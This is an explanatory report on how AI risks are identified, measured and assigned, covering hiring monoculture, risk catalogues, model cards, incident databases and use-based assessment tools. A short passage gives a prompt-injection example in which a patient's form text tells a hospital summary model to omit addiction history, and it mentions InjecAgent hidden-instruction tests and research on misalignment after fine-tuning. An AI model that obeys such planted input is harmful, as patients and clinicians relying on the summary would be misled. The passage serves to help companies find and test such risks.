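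Although the correlation shows that the pattern of bias stayed the same, the size of the bias changed. In Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell from about 22% to about 10% once the model had instructions. A developer's test can therefore predict which occupations will show bias, and in which direction, much better than it can predict how large the bias will be. The pattern was less stable for some other traits, with correlations as low as 0.42 for nationality and 0.47 for sexual orientation. Sivakumar and colleagues also tried several instructions meant to reduce bias, but none worked consistently.

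A recruitment firm that only writes instructions for a model will probably inherit the model's pattern of bias. If the firm trains the model on its own past hiring decisions, which the developer has never seen, the bias in those decisions may matter more.

### When every firm rejects the same person

Testing each adapted version separately would still miss harms that come from many companies relying on one supplier. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) describes the case of Kyle Behm, whose job applications failed repeatedly. He eventually learned that all the firms used the same hiring algorithm, which seems to have marked him down because of a mental health condition.

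*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls this "outcome homogenization" and proposes that it will increase as companies share more components. To measure it, researchers compare the share of people whom every firm rejects with the share they would expect if the firms decided independently:

Expected share rejected everywhere = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

Here s₁ is the share of applicants that the first firm accepts, and so on for all k firms.

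Suppose eight people apply to the same three firms, and each firm accepts four of them. If the firms decided independently, we would expect all three to reject 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, of the applicants, which is one person. Now suppose the first firm accepts Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev, the second accepts Ana, Ben, Cleo and Eli, and the third accepts Ana, Ben, Dev and Fay. Gus and Hana are rejected by all three, so the share is 25%, twice what we would expect from independent decisions. If all three firms used the same model with the same instructions, they would accept the same four people and reject the other four, raising the share to 50%, four times the expected level. Each firm's records would look the same in all three cases, with four acceptances out of eight.

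In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) applied this measure to data covering 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The company pymetrics had screened all the applications between 2018 and 2022, using algorithms that scored how applicants played online games. These algorithms weren't language models, and pymetrics built them for hiring, but the employers relied on a shared supplier in much the same way.

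Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. Pymetrics rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so if its decisions were independent, about 3% of these people would have been rejected for all four (0.418⁴). Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% were rejected for all ten, compared with an expected 0.02%. The expected figures are rough because some positions are much harder to get than others. Bommasani and colleagues accounted for this in their own calculation and still found more people rejected for every position they applied for than expected by chance.

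Some of the excess may be harmless. Many firms will reject an applicant who lacks skills that most employers want, even if each firm judges her separately. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented CVs to 108 large US firms, and the pattern of rejections was close to what independent decisions would produce. But the researchers had designed the CVs to be equally appealing, so none of the candidates was generally weak. The comparison therefore can't fully separate the effect of a shared supplier from ordinary differences between applicants.

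The rejected applicants could still have succeeded elsewhere. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, and 52 models recommended even the least successful applicant. But people apply to only a few jobs, often similar ones. In the simulation, people needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

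A single assessment of a supplier can also miss a problem in individual deployments. In the same data, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants across all positions. The ratio is 0.90, above the 0.8 that US guidelines use as a warning level for discrimination. When Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, they found a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants in 10.6% of positions.

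Economists and philosophers disagree about whether a shared algorithm is bad overall. Firms still have the same jobs to fill, so when one applicant is rejected, another usually gets the job. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* therefore looks at who ends up with the jobs, and suggests that even complete reliance on one algorithm may be fairly benign. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reviews theoretical work in which firms that share an algorithm can end up with weaker staff, while applicants can do better on average. A better average outcome does little to help someone like Behm, who is rejected every time.

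### What a developer can assess once

A developer can usefully assess some things just once, such as what the training data contained and which occupations the model associates with men or women. Hazardous knowledge also seems to survive adaptation better than the model's tendency to refuse to share it. The risk tiers in the EU's Code of Practice depend mainly on capabilities, so they may remain more reliable after adaptation than a refusal rate. However, new training or tools can add abilities that the developer never measured.

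Examining the original model may reveal some of what will go wrong after adaptation. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of models while the models read test questions, before any narrow training. They could partly predict from these recordings how well aligned the answers to each question would be after the training. If this also works for ordinary adaptations, a developer could tell its customers which subjects to test first.

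Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues argue in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that no set of questions put to a model from outside can guarantee that it will stay aligned after an update. Two models that pass the same test could still react differently to the same harmless training afterwards.

The developer could also adapt the model in a few typical ways before release and test the results. That would catch some common problems, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Five languages and four fields of work, each with or without documents and with or without tools, make 80 versions. The medical software company has to test only the version it sells, but it must repeat the test whenever it changes the training, instructions, documents or tools.

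## How much the catalogues miss

Nobody can measure a catalogue's coverage exactly, because that would take a complete list of real risks. Researchers instead compare a catalogue with other incomplete sources, such as other catalogues, the risks that developers report for their own models, or harms reported in the news. They can find gaps this way, but they can't prove that a catalogue is complete.

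### Catalogues compared with each other

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) explain in *The AI Risk Repository* how they compiled a very large collection of risk catalogues, usually called the MIT AI Risk Repository. They searched academic databases in April 2024 for documents that classify AI risks in general, and gathered 17,288, including some suggested by experts. Software sorted the most promising titles to the front based on their early choices, so they could stop after screening 7,945. They read 91 in full and kept 43. Experts and readers have since recommended others, and the March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

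The team copied each risk as its authors had presented it, then sorted the risks by subject. They began with an existing list of language-model risks and changed its categories until the rest of the risks fitted, which gave them 7 domains and 24 subdomains. Fraud, for example, is part of a subdomain of "Malicious actors & misuse".

The repository has 1,725 entries but fewer different risks, because the same privacy problem counts twice if two documents warn of it. Some entries, such as "Governance - Regulation", don't describe a risk.

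The average document covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and individual documents cover between 1 and 20. When the repository launched, MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reported that even the most thorough document missed about 30% of the risks. Only 7% of the documents in the current version mention risks from several AI systems interacting. This gap could matter to the online shop if customers start sending their own agents to ask for refunds.

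On a rough count, the fifteen risks in the EDPS guidance fall into about eight subdomains, and the four fixed risks in the EU's Code of Practice fall into three or four. Both lists are narrow on purpose, but a company that used either as its only checklist would miss many risks.

The average of 8 subdomains per document probably overstates coverage, because a document counts as covering a subdomain if it includes a single risk from it. The 24 subdomains also come from the documents, so a risk missing from all 74 can't show up as a gap. Slattery and colleagues left out non-English documents and those about a single industry. They suggest that people in a narrow field such as medical diagnostics might benefit from a specialised list.

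Version 4 of the MIT AI Risk Repository added nine documents and about 200 risk categories, according to its *Repository Update* (2025). Some of these categories could be older entries in new words, so the number that fit none of the existing subdomains would be a better sign of whether many risks are still missing.

### What developers report about their own models

Developers know their own models better than the writers of general catalogues do, so their reports might fill some of the gaps. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) collected model cards from Hugging Face, a website where companies and individuals share AI models. In July 2024 the site held 765,973 models, of which 461,181 had a card. A search of the cards found sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar subjects in 64,116 of them, or 14%.

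About 85% of those 64,116 cards held no substantive information about risks. Nearly all of these still had the site's template text, with no details filled in. That leaves 9,668 cards with real content about risks, or about 2% of all the cards.

Most developers had also copied their text. Of the 64,116 risk sections, 96% were exact duplicates. Rao and colleagues kept one card for each distinct text, which left 2,672 cards. They had the language model GPT-4o turn these texts into short statements in a fixed form, such as "Underperforms on non-English languages". Merging statements with the same meaning left 2,863 distinct risks. GPT-4o agreed with human readers on 90% of a sample when it extracted risks and on 84% when it sorted them into categories, so some of the labels are wrong.

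The entries vary a lot in quality. A hospital could use a warning not to rely on a model alone for urgent medical decisions, but would learn little from "makes mistakes" or "generates confusion". Some entries are very specific, such as a bias "toward anime female characters".

Rao and colleagues also looked at an earlier collection of cards from October 2022. Between then and 2024, the share of cards with a risk section fell from 17% to 14%, and the average risk section with its own text became shorter.

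### Why copied cards matter

Rao and colleagues suspect this decline happened because many newer models are adapted from older ones, and the people who adapt them reuse the original risk section. Copied text about the original training data will still be correct, but text about safeguards may not be, because further training can weaken them. If the online shop published its adapted model with the original card, a reader would have no way to know if the safeguards had been weakened.

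A copied warning can also describe a problem that no longer exists. For example, the original model might be bad at Japanese, and a company might have trained it further to fix that.

Copied text can make it look as if many people checked for a risk. If 500 cards contain the same paragraph about bias, one developer may have run a test and the other 499 may have pasted the result. Rao and colleagues kept only the most downloaded card for each text, so their catalogue can't show whether anyone tested the adapted versions. Readers can use it to find possible risks for a type of model, but it provides little evidence of which problems a particular model has.

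### Comparing both lists with incidents

Rao and colleagues then compared the developers' risks with the MIT repository and with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm. The database's design drew on aviation's shared accident records and a public list of software vulnerabilities, according to its founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020). Contributors submit reports, mostly from the news, and editors group those about the same event. The database had reached incident number 1618 by the end of July 2026 (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2026).

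The comparison used older versions of both sources, with 967 risks in the repository and 869 incidents in the database. GPT-4o sorted the developers' risks and the incidents into the seven MIT domains, while the repository already had labels from its own team:

| Domain | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and toxic content, plus failures of the AI system itself | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
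| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The first row combines two domains, and its figure for researchers is what remains after subtracting the other rows from 100%.

Developers mostly wrote about problems they could see in their own tests, such as biased or wrong output, which make up about half of the incidents. They wrote very little about people who use a model to do harm, although fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone account for 15% of incidents. One scam used deepfake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada. The closest entry in a developer's model card may be one like "outputs realistic faces", listed for a video model. It describes the ability behind such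 a scam but doesn't mention scams.

Rao and colleagues think both groups underestimate malicious use because it depends on unpredictable human behaviour. Tools that show developers the possible risks of a described use might help. By contrast, researchers give social and economic harm far more space than it takes up among incidents. Rao and colleagues defend the researchers because such harms develop slowly and rarely make the news.

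The comparison includes all 37,401 mentions of risks in the cards, even copies, so one widely copied text could count as much as thousands of original ones. The reported shares are almost the same for the 2,863 distinct risks, though, so the copies may have made little difference.

A bigger problem is that these percentages measure emphasis rather than coverage. In a catalogue of 100 entries, four well-chosen entries about malicious use might cover every kind of fraud in the database. Another catalogue might have 22 entries about deepfakes and none about phishing. The gap between 4% and 22% is a good reason to look harder at fraud, but it doesn't mean that developers missed 18% of the incidents.

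A long list can also be narrow. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) sorts publicly reported failures of AI agents by where companies use the agents, into twelve categories such as coding agents and browser agents. It compares these categories with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. All 1,054 tests fall into three of the twelve categories.

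### Checking each incident against an earlier list

Researchers can measure coverage more directly by checking, for each incident, whether the company involved had already listed that kind of risk. This requires dated lists. Companies on US stock markets publish such lists every year because they must tell investors about risks that could affect the value of their shares.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) gathered 9,001 incidents from three databases. For 1,901 of them, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident. Language models sorted the incidents and the companies' warnings into the 24 MIT subdomains. In 45% of cases, a company had named the type of risk before the incident. In another 5% it named the risk only afterwards, and in the remaining half it did not name it at all.

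Companies missed some types of harm far more often than others. They listed the right risk type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society at large. One such harm occurred when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Companies write these lists for investors, so they have little reason to include harm that costs them nothing. Their reporting is improving, however. The share of incidents with an unlisted risk type fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

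Companies that only used someone else's AI system had named the type of risk beforehand in 24% of their incidents, compared with 58% for companies that supplied one. A recruitment firm or hospital may be in the same position, because it knows its own work well but may know much less about how AI fails.

The result also depends on how broad the categories are. Allmendinger and colleagues repeated the check with the 7 domains in place of the 24 subdomains, and then counted an incident as listed if the company had mentioned any harm from AI at all:

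| What counts as a match | All incidents missed | Harms to society missed |
|---|---|---|
| Same subdomain (24) | 50% | 98% |
| Same domain (7) | 42% | 58% |
| Any harm from AI | 26% | 33% |

The companies' warnings are the same in all three rows. When the 7 domains are used as categories, a company that warned about inaccurate chatbot answers would get credit for warning about damage to public debate, because both belong under misinformation. Anyone who reports that a catalogue covers 90% of incidents should also report how many categories they used.

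Even matching by the 24 subdomains is fairly lenient. Two language models separately checked 94 incidents that the study had counted as covered. Each found that the company's warning described the harm in 89 cases, but one of them judged 43 of those warnings to be only general. For example, Microsoft's sentence "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as a match for an incident in which its Bing chatbot made things up in long conversations. A few matches were wrong, such as the one between Tesla's warnings about its cars and an incident in which its factory robots performed poorly.

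A hospital could have the same problem with its own risk list. The entry "inaccurate output" would cover a patient summary that leaves out a drug allergy. But if staff took the entry to mean invented facts, they would only check whether the statements in the summary were true, and would miss the omission.

### What incident records leave out

Incident databases mostly contain what journalists chose to report and what editors then had time to process. This limits the comparison with incidents, even though it seems the most solid of the three because the harm actually happened. A fake video of a politician makes the news, but an applicant who ranks 180th out of 200 for no good reason usually doesn't know it, so she can't tell a journalist. Some harms reach authorities through legal reporting duties, but outsiders may never see those reports.

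Editors' choices about where to search can greatly affect which incidents a database contains. Atherton describes how fake videos around an election in Kosovo led him to search local news for older cases, which added a large group of incidents from Kosovo to the database. He warns readers not to treat such groups as a measure of how often harm occurs.

The share of incidents that involve malicious use also varies widely between collections. It is 22% of the incidents that Rao and colleagues studied but 43% of the 9,001 that Allmendinger and colleagues gathered. Among the 1,901 that they could match to company reports, it falls to 8%, partly because many records of misuse don't name the company behind the AI. Another large collection, the OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, had about 18,900 entries in November 2026. It draws on news articles and includes events that could have led to harm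 but didn't.

These shares are not rates. A rate is the number of incidents divided by the number of times people used the system, or at least by the number of systems. Suppose, with invented figures, that a database contains 50 incidents involving customer-service agents and 5 involving tools that summarise medical notes. If companies run 100,000 such agents and hospitals run 1,000 such tools, there are 0.5 incidents per thousand agents and 5 per thousand tools, so the rate is ten times higher for the medical tools even though they account for fewer incidents.

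*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes estimates of use for this purpose, along with corrections for late reports and changes in public attention. Good estimates of use are often hard to get. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) uses official sources such as vehicle crash filings where they exist, and experts' guesses otherwise. It recommends giving no estimate if the plausible range for a harm spans more than a factor of 100. That seems sensible, although it leaves a developer without an estimate for the likelihood column.

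### Estimating the risks on neither list

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, then counting how many fish in a second catch carry a mark. This method, called capture-recapture, also gives a rough estimate of how many risks nobody has listed. Researchers have used it for software inspections and security audits. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) tests it, with artificial data, on AI agents' actions that are missing from logs.

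For two lists of risks, the formula is:

Estimated total = (risks on the first list × risks on the second list) / risks on both lists

Suppose two teams at the medical software company separately list what could go wrong with the summary tool. The first team lists 40 risks and the second lists 30, with 20 in common. The second team found 20 of the first team's 40, or half. If it found half of all the risks too, then its 30 risks are half of the total, which must be about 60:

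40 × 30 / 20 = 60

The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 20, or 50, different risks. About 10 are therefore on neither list.

The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that every risk is equally easy to find. Neither assumption holds when the teams think alike. Suppose the tool has 100 risks, of which 50 are obvious to engineers and 50 would occur only to a nurse. Two teams of engineers each find 40 of the obvious risks and none of the other 50. By chance they would have about 32 in common, so the estimate is 40 × 40 / 32, or 50. Their lists together contain 48 risks, so the teams conclude that they have missed two when they have missed 52.

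The estimate can also be too high. If one team concentrates on privacy and the other on medical errors, their lists of 40 and 30 risks might share only five, which would give an estimated total of 240. The estimate also depends on someone's judgement of which entries mean the same thing. With 15 matches instead of 20 it rises to 80, and with 25 it drops to 48. Broad categories create more matches, so they make a list look more complete here too.

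Published catalogues aren't ideal for this calculation because their authors borrow from one another. Slattery and colleagues, for example, based their categories on an earlier list. The software company would do better to have engineers and nurses write separate lists before they talk to each other. If both groups could still miss the same risks, such as those that arise when a patient reads the summary, the company should treat the estimate as a minimum. It would still have to find out what the missing risks are and whether any could hurt a patient.

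## Finding risks from a described use

A medical software company knows what its product is for, while a general catalogue is written without that knowledge. A use-based method starts with a description of the planned use, then either selects the relevant risks from a list or generates new ones.

In *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers have published many lists of risks and many benchmarks (standard tests of a model), but little guidance on which risks matter for a particular product. A list can define hallucination (a model inventing facts), and a benchmark can measure how often a model hallucinates, but a company can't learn from either whether to worry about hallucination in its own product.

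IBM's AI Risk Atlas lists the lack of a described use as a risk in itself. Its page *Incomplete usage definition risk for AI* explains that people may struggle to identify and reduce a model's risks if nobody has specified how, where and for what they will use it. The medical software company can deal with this risk by writing a good description. An upstream developer always has the risk, and could only remove it by restricting the model to a few uses.

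### Selecting risks with questions

Piorkowski and colleagues, who work at IBM, divide an AI product into six parts. The *use case* is a broad field such as hiring, which often has its own laws. The *use* is the specific problem, such as analysing videos of job interviews, and the *context* includes who uses the output and where it goes. The other parts are the training data, the model and the prompt (the text that the model receives, including its instructions). They set four requirements for a method of finding risks:

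- It should look for risks in all six parts.
- The use should decide which risks matter.
- It should link each risk to the part it comes from and to the stage at which someone can check for it.
- People who know little about AI risks should be able to follow it.

Linking risks to stages matters because no one knows the whole product. A product manager knows who will read the output, while a data scientist is more likely to know what the model's documentation contains.

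To try this out, Piorkowski and colleagues took five risks from the AI Risk Atlas and asked five researchers, one of them an author of the paper, when each risk could arise. The researchers identified 14 conditions. For example, if people write any of the model's input, it could contain instructions that make the model produce falsehoods. The team turned the conditions into questions and sorted them into three questionnaires, one each for the stages when a company defines the use, chooses a model and builds the product. The answers produce a list of "potential" risks, which people then review against the description of the use.

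They also expect companies to save money by identifying a model's own risks once and reusing the results for other products. Reuse should work for facts about the training data, but it is less safe for findings about the model's behaviour, because adapting the model can change how it behaves.

### The hospital's summary tool, question by question

Piorkowski and colleagues illustrate the questionnaires with a chatbot for a visitor centre, but the same questions work for the hospital's summary tool. Suppose that a product manager at the medical software company answers the questions about the use and a data scientist answers the rest:

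| Question (shortened) | Invented answer |
|---|---|
| What problem are you solving? | The next doctor on shift has no time to read forty pages of notes |
| Who will use the output? | Doctors who take over patients |
| Who will it affect? | Patients, who never see the summary |
| What is its role in the larger solution? | It opens on the handover screen, with the full notes one click away |
| What data goes in? | Doctors' and nurses' notes, plus forms that patients fill in |
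| Will people write any of the input? | Yes |
| Could the users include malicious people outside the company? | No, only hospital staff can log in |
| Could malicious users send input and see the output? | No |
| Did anyone screen the training data for hateful content, find any and remove it? | Not in the documentation |
| Do the model's terms permit this use? | Only if a clinician checks the output |

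The answers point to a risk of hallucination, because the tool is generative and people write some of its input. They also point to toxic output, because there is no evidence that anyone screened the training data. The reviewers would probably give toxic output a low priority, since only doctors read the summaries. The model's terms of use also need attention. If a busy doctor never opens the full notes, it is doubtful whether a clinician has checked anything.

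The answers don't flag prompt injection, in which someone manipulates the model through its input. This looks like a mistake, because a patient who wants stronger painkillers could write on the form that the summary should leave out any history of addiction. The patient isn't a user of the tool and never sees its output, so a product manager could answer both questions about malicious users honestly and still miss this risk.

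The reviewers now have to work out what hallucination would mean on a ward. They should consider omissions as well as invented facts, because a tool that turns forty pages into half a page has to leave out nearly everything. They might write down a specific event: the summary omits a penicillin allergy that a night nurse recorded, the next doctor doesn't open the notes, and the patient gets penicillin.

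The company can test for this. Suppose it runs the tool on 400 old records that mention a serious drug allergy, and 6 of the summaries (1.5%) leave the allergy out. If the hospital produces 40,000 summaries a year and one in ten concerns a patient with such an allergy, about 60 summaries a year will omit one. If doctors prescribe the drug in question in a tenth of these cases, and a pharmacist catches half of the mistakes, about three patients a year will get a drug they are allergic to. The company could copy allergies straight from the patient's record to the top of the page, without using the language model.

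A fixed list would have partly helped the company. NIST's list of twelve risks includes confabulation and gives a false patient summary as an example. The described use adds the reader, the patient, the sequence of events and a test, which give the company a rough estimate of the risk and an easy fix. It also lets the company spend less time on risks such as weapons knowledge.

But people supplied the best ideas here. None of the published questions covers what a summary might leave out, or whether someone who isn't a user can write part of the input. Piorkowski and colleagues present the questionnaires as an early design and didn't test whether teams find more risks with them. The questionnaires also leave out risks that don't belong to any part of the system, such as effects on jobs and communities, so they wouldn't prompt anyone to ask whether junior doctors will get worse at reading notes.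 Piorkowski and colleagues warn readers to cover these risks some other way.

### Imagining uses and harms

Many teams don't have a full description of the use, or have described only the use they want. People may then have to imagine other uses. In *AI Risk Profiles*, Sherman and Eisenberg (2024) give this job to experts. They work at Credo AI, an AI governance company, and wrote risk reports on five products, including Claude and GitHub Copilot.

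The expert starts with public information about a product, such as research papers, marketing material and independent tests. For each of nine categories, including privacy, misuse and long-term risk, the expert looks for scenarios in which the product could cause harm, whether or not the developer intended that use. In the finished profile, the expert describes these scenarios, notes which categories apply and whether the developer has done anything about them, and checks the product against eight laws and standards.

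Sherman and Eisenberg wrote the profiles for corporate buyers and regulators, who could use them to compare suppliers quickly. The summary table is crude. A tick means only that the developer has done more about a risk than someone who trained a model purely for performance. The table also gives a remote risk the same weight as an immediate one, such as racial stereotypes in hiring decisions. They acknowledge that finding the scenarios leaves "significant latitude for subjectivity".

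A language model can list many more uses of a technology than an expert has time to list. *ExploreGen* (Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2024) gives GPT-4 the name of a technology, which in the paper's test was facial recognition and analysis. GPT-4 suggests uses in 46 fields, from education to farming, and describes each use by its field, its purpose, the capability it needs, who runs the system and who it affects. It also marks each use as existing, upcoming or unlikely. A second prompt has GPT-4 sort the uses into the risk levels of the EU's AI Act.

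ExploreGen produced 138 uses, of which GPT-4 classed 10 as prohibited, 66 as high-risk and 62 as limited or low risk. This gives a developer a list of uses with their legal risk levels, but someone still has to work out what could go wrong in each.

Herdel and colleagues showed the results to 12 AI developers and 13 compliance experts. By majority vote, the compliance experts agreed with 94.5% of the classifications. That figure may overstate the tool's accuracy, because the experts saw GPT-4's answer and its reasons before giving their own. They agreed only moderately with each other, and Herdel and colleagues suspect that some simply accepted the label. The developers didn't see the labels, and rated most uses as only slightly or moderately risky for society, although GPT-4 had put 55% of the uses in the top two levels. Developers could at least use a list with risk levels to see which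 uses they should get legal advice on.

*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that suggests possible harms as well as uses. The tool works inside the software in which people write prompts for a language model. It compares the user's prompt with more than 3,000 news reports about AI failures and shows an alert if some are similar. A language model next suggests uses of the product, including high-stakes and malicious ones, and then the people each use would affect and how it might harm them. The user can edit, delete or add to the suggestions and export the result. For a prompt that detects abusive text, the tool suggested that personnel departments might screen job applicants with it, which surprised many of the people who tried the tool.

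The study of Farsight involved 42 people at Google. Each person listed possible harms of an email summariser without help, then harms of an abuse detector using one of three aids, then harms of an article summariser without help. Fourteen people used the full version of Farsight, fourteen a simpler version, and fourteen a written guide that combined existing advice. On average, people who had used the full version found 2.42 more harms in the last task than in the first, those who had used the simpler version found 3.00 more, and those who had used the guide found 0.14 fewer.

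Many participants also changed how they thought about the problem. Before using the tool, most had started from ways the model could fail, but afterwards more started from who would use the product and for what. This is probably the most encouraging result for use-based methods, though the last task came straight after the tool, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

People also found about four more harms with either version of Farsight than with the guide, but that count includes harms that Farsight suggested and they accepted. Seven raters then scored the harms, and the average likelihood and severity were no higher with Farsight. This might mean the extra harms were as serious as the others, but the raters barely agreed with each other. For example, three raters scored the likelihood that a wrong summary could damage a journalist's reputation as 1, 4 and 3 on a scale from 1 to 4.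 The study is good evidence that people list more harms with Farsight, but weak evidence about whether they find the important ones.

Some participants also felt anxious because Farsight gave them problems without solutions. Vague problems are especially hard to act on, so newer tools are designed to produce more specific ones. The prompt in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) has GPT-4.1 describe one risk of a given use in under ten words. It gives "Creates bias in the system" as a bad answer and "Misclassifies resumes from non-English names as lower quality" as a good one. The recruitment firm could test for the second risk in an afternoon by changing the names on a few hundred CVs.

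### Looking for evidence

A language model can suggest a harm that has never happened and perhaps never will, so some tools look for records of real problems. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) uses the model cards from their catalogue. Given a description of a new model, it looks for the most similar models among 2,672 cards and for related cases among 649 incidents. GPT-4o then rewrites the risks from these sources to suit the new model. ExploreGen suggests uses, RiskRAG keeps the four most likely, and GPT-4o matches the risks to them. The finished report also contains countermeasures from the cards.

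The team tested the retrieval step by having RiskRAG reconstruct the risks listed in 215 popular model cards. Using the ten most similar cards, it found 75% of the risks that developers had listed, but only 20% of the risks it retrieved matched a listed one. Many of the unmatched risks may well be real, since most cards are incomplete. The test measures agreement with what developers already write, so RiskRAG could score well and still miss the malicious uses that developers tend to leave out.

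In a first study, 50 developers wrote emails asking their manager for permission to use a model in a hiring chatbot, using both an ordinary model card and a RiskRAG report, and 74% preferred the report. In a second study, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two models for a task in the media industry. They were more cautious with RiskRAG and gave better reasons for their choice, though a report can help people decide more carefully even if it leaves out some risks.

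RiskRAG's ranking is less convincing. A risk ranks higher if it affects more of the four uses or has already caused harm somewhere. If one of the four uses were a summary tool for hospitals, the risk of omitting a patient's allergy could rank below a vague entry about biased output, because the omission would affect only that use while biased output would probably affect all four. Rao and colleagues call the ranking a simple first method.

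*LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026), a newer tool from IBM, is designed to show why each risk is relevant to a described use. It takes a description of the use and a list of risks, which in the tests was the 24 subdomains of the MIT repository. For each risk, it forms a claim such as "unfair discrimination is a risk in voice control for cars" and splits it into smaller claims about parts of the use. It searches the web for each smaller claim and estimates whether the pages it finds support or contradict it. If more than half of the smaller claims have support, LITMUS counts the risk as relevant. The output is a card that lists the sources on both sides.

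The test used 200 real incidents, which a language model had rewritten as neutral descriptions of a use, and 120 invented pairs in which the risk shouldn't apply. LITMUS correctly flagged the risk in 196 of the 200 incidents and wrongly flagged it in 33 of the 120 invented pairs. GPT-OSS-120B, an ordinary language model, did about as well without any search, correctly flagging 199 incidents and wrongly flagging 32 pairs.

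The main advantage of LITMUS is that a reader can check its sources. Only 14 of the ordinary model's 75 citations were correct in every detail. Tirupathi and colleagues also found LITMUS more consistent when they reversed the wording and claimed that a risk did *not* apply. The ordinary model then wrongly flagged 55 of the 120 pairs, while LITMUS wrongly flagged 11. But LITMUS's answers also depend on the wording. It missed 23 of the real incidents with the reversed wording, up from 4 with the original wording.

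LITMUS made one of its mistakes on the case of Zillow, a property company that closed its home-buying business after its software predicted prices badly. Given a neutral description of software that predicts house prices, LITMUS found research on very accurate models and concluded that poor performance wasn't a relevant risk. The research may have been right about those models, but it couldn't show how accurate Zillow's software would be when the company used it to buy houses.

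LITMUS also treats a lack of evidence as evidence against a risk. It would probably accept the missing allergy as a risk, because people have written a lot about errors in medical summaries. But if the online shop's agent started negotiating refunds with customers' own agents, LITMUS might find too little written about such cases and reject the risk. Tirupathi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend using the tool alongside experts who try to anticipate new hazards.

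### From a sample of uses to all of them

An upstream developer could describe its model to ExploreGen or a similar tool, get a list of a few hundred uses and look for risks in each. It would probably find some risks that its own staff had missed. Whether it could conclude anything about uses not on the list depends on how the tool chose the list.

Herdel and colleagues compared ExploreGen's 138 uses of facial recognition with 75 they had collected from research papers. ExploreGen found 72 of the 75, or 96%, counting loose matches. One of the three it missed was smart glasses that display the names of people the wearer meets. GPT-4 was probably trained on similar papers, so the result mainly shows that it can reproduce uses people have already written about. Sixteen of its uses, such as checking the identity of asylum seekers, appeared in none of the roughly 3 million papers the team searched.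 The team thinks even these probably came from news or social media in the training data.

A language model's safeguards can also keep it from suggesting the most dangerous uses, the ones a developer most needs to know about. Herdel and colleagues call comprehensive coverage "practically unattainable" and did not aim for it.

Even a perfectly random sample would prove less than it seems to. Suppose a developer examines n random uses and finds serious harm in none of them. The largest share of harmful uses that is still compatible with this result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

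Largest plausible share = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 138 uses this is about 2%. If the model has 10,000 uses, more than 200 of them could still be seriously harmful.

The total harm is even harder to estimate, because a few uses may cause most of it. Suppose that 9,999 uses each cause €1,000 of harm a year and one causes €20 million, for a total of about €30 million. A developer who samples 138 uses at random has a 98.6% chance of missing the worst one and estimating the total at €10 million. If the sample includes it, the estimate is about €1.5 billion.

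It therefore makes sense to look for bad uses on purpose, as Farsight does with its high-stakes and malicious categories and as the EU's Code of Practice does with its scenarios. A developer that does this will find more problems per use examined, but can't tell from them how common problems are. Still, a single harmful use disproves the claim that a model is safe for every use, which no number of harmless uses could prove.

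A sample of uses can support a claim about other uses when there is reason to expect them to be alike. If a model invents a source in 1% to 2% of its answers in each of fifty very different fields, a developer can reasonably expect a similar rate in the fifty-first, until someone adapts the model. The developer still wouldn't know how much harm an invented source would do in that field.

A developer that hosts its model could sample real requests instead of imagined uses. This would avoid the tool's bias, but the sample would cover only current uses of the model.

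Downstream companies have a smaller version of the same problem, because uses change. The medical software company described its tool as a handover aid for doctors. If hospital staff start using it to draft letters to insurers, someone has to notice the new use and answer the questions again. Tirupathi and colleagues suggest that software could compare the old and new descriptions and work out which risks still apply, but someone would first have to write the new description.

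## Who is assigned which risk

Suppose a medical software company sells a hospital a summary tool for handovers between doctors, and hospital staff start using it to draft letters to insurers. The developer of the underlying model does not know about the letters, and the hospital assumes that the software company tested the tool. A catalogue could list "invented diagnosis in a letter to an insurer" without settling which of the three has to prevent it.

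Regulators and risk managers have four main rules for assigning a risk. They can assign it by role, so that every deployer, for example, has the same duties. Companies then know their duties in advance, but a company's role doesn't always match what it can do. They can assign it to whoever declared the system's purpose, which works well for a heart monitor but badly for software sold as useful for almost anything. They can leave it with the original developer until someone else modifies the product enough, which requires a good way to measure how much modification is enough. Or they can assign it to whoever has the information and the ability to act.

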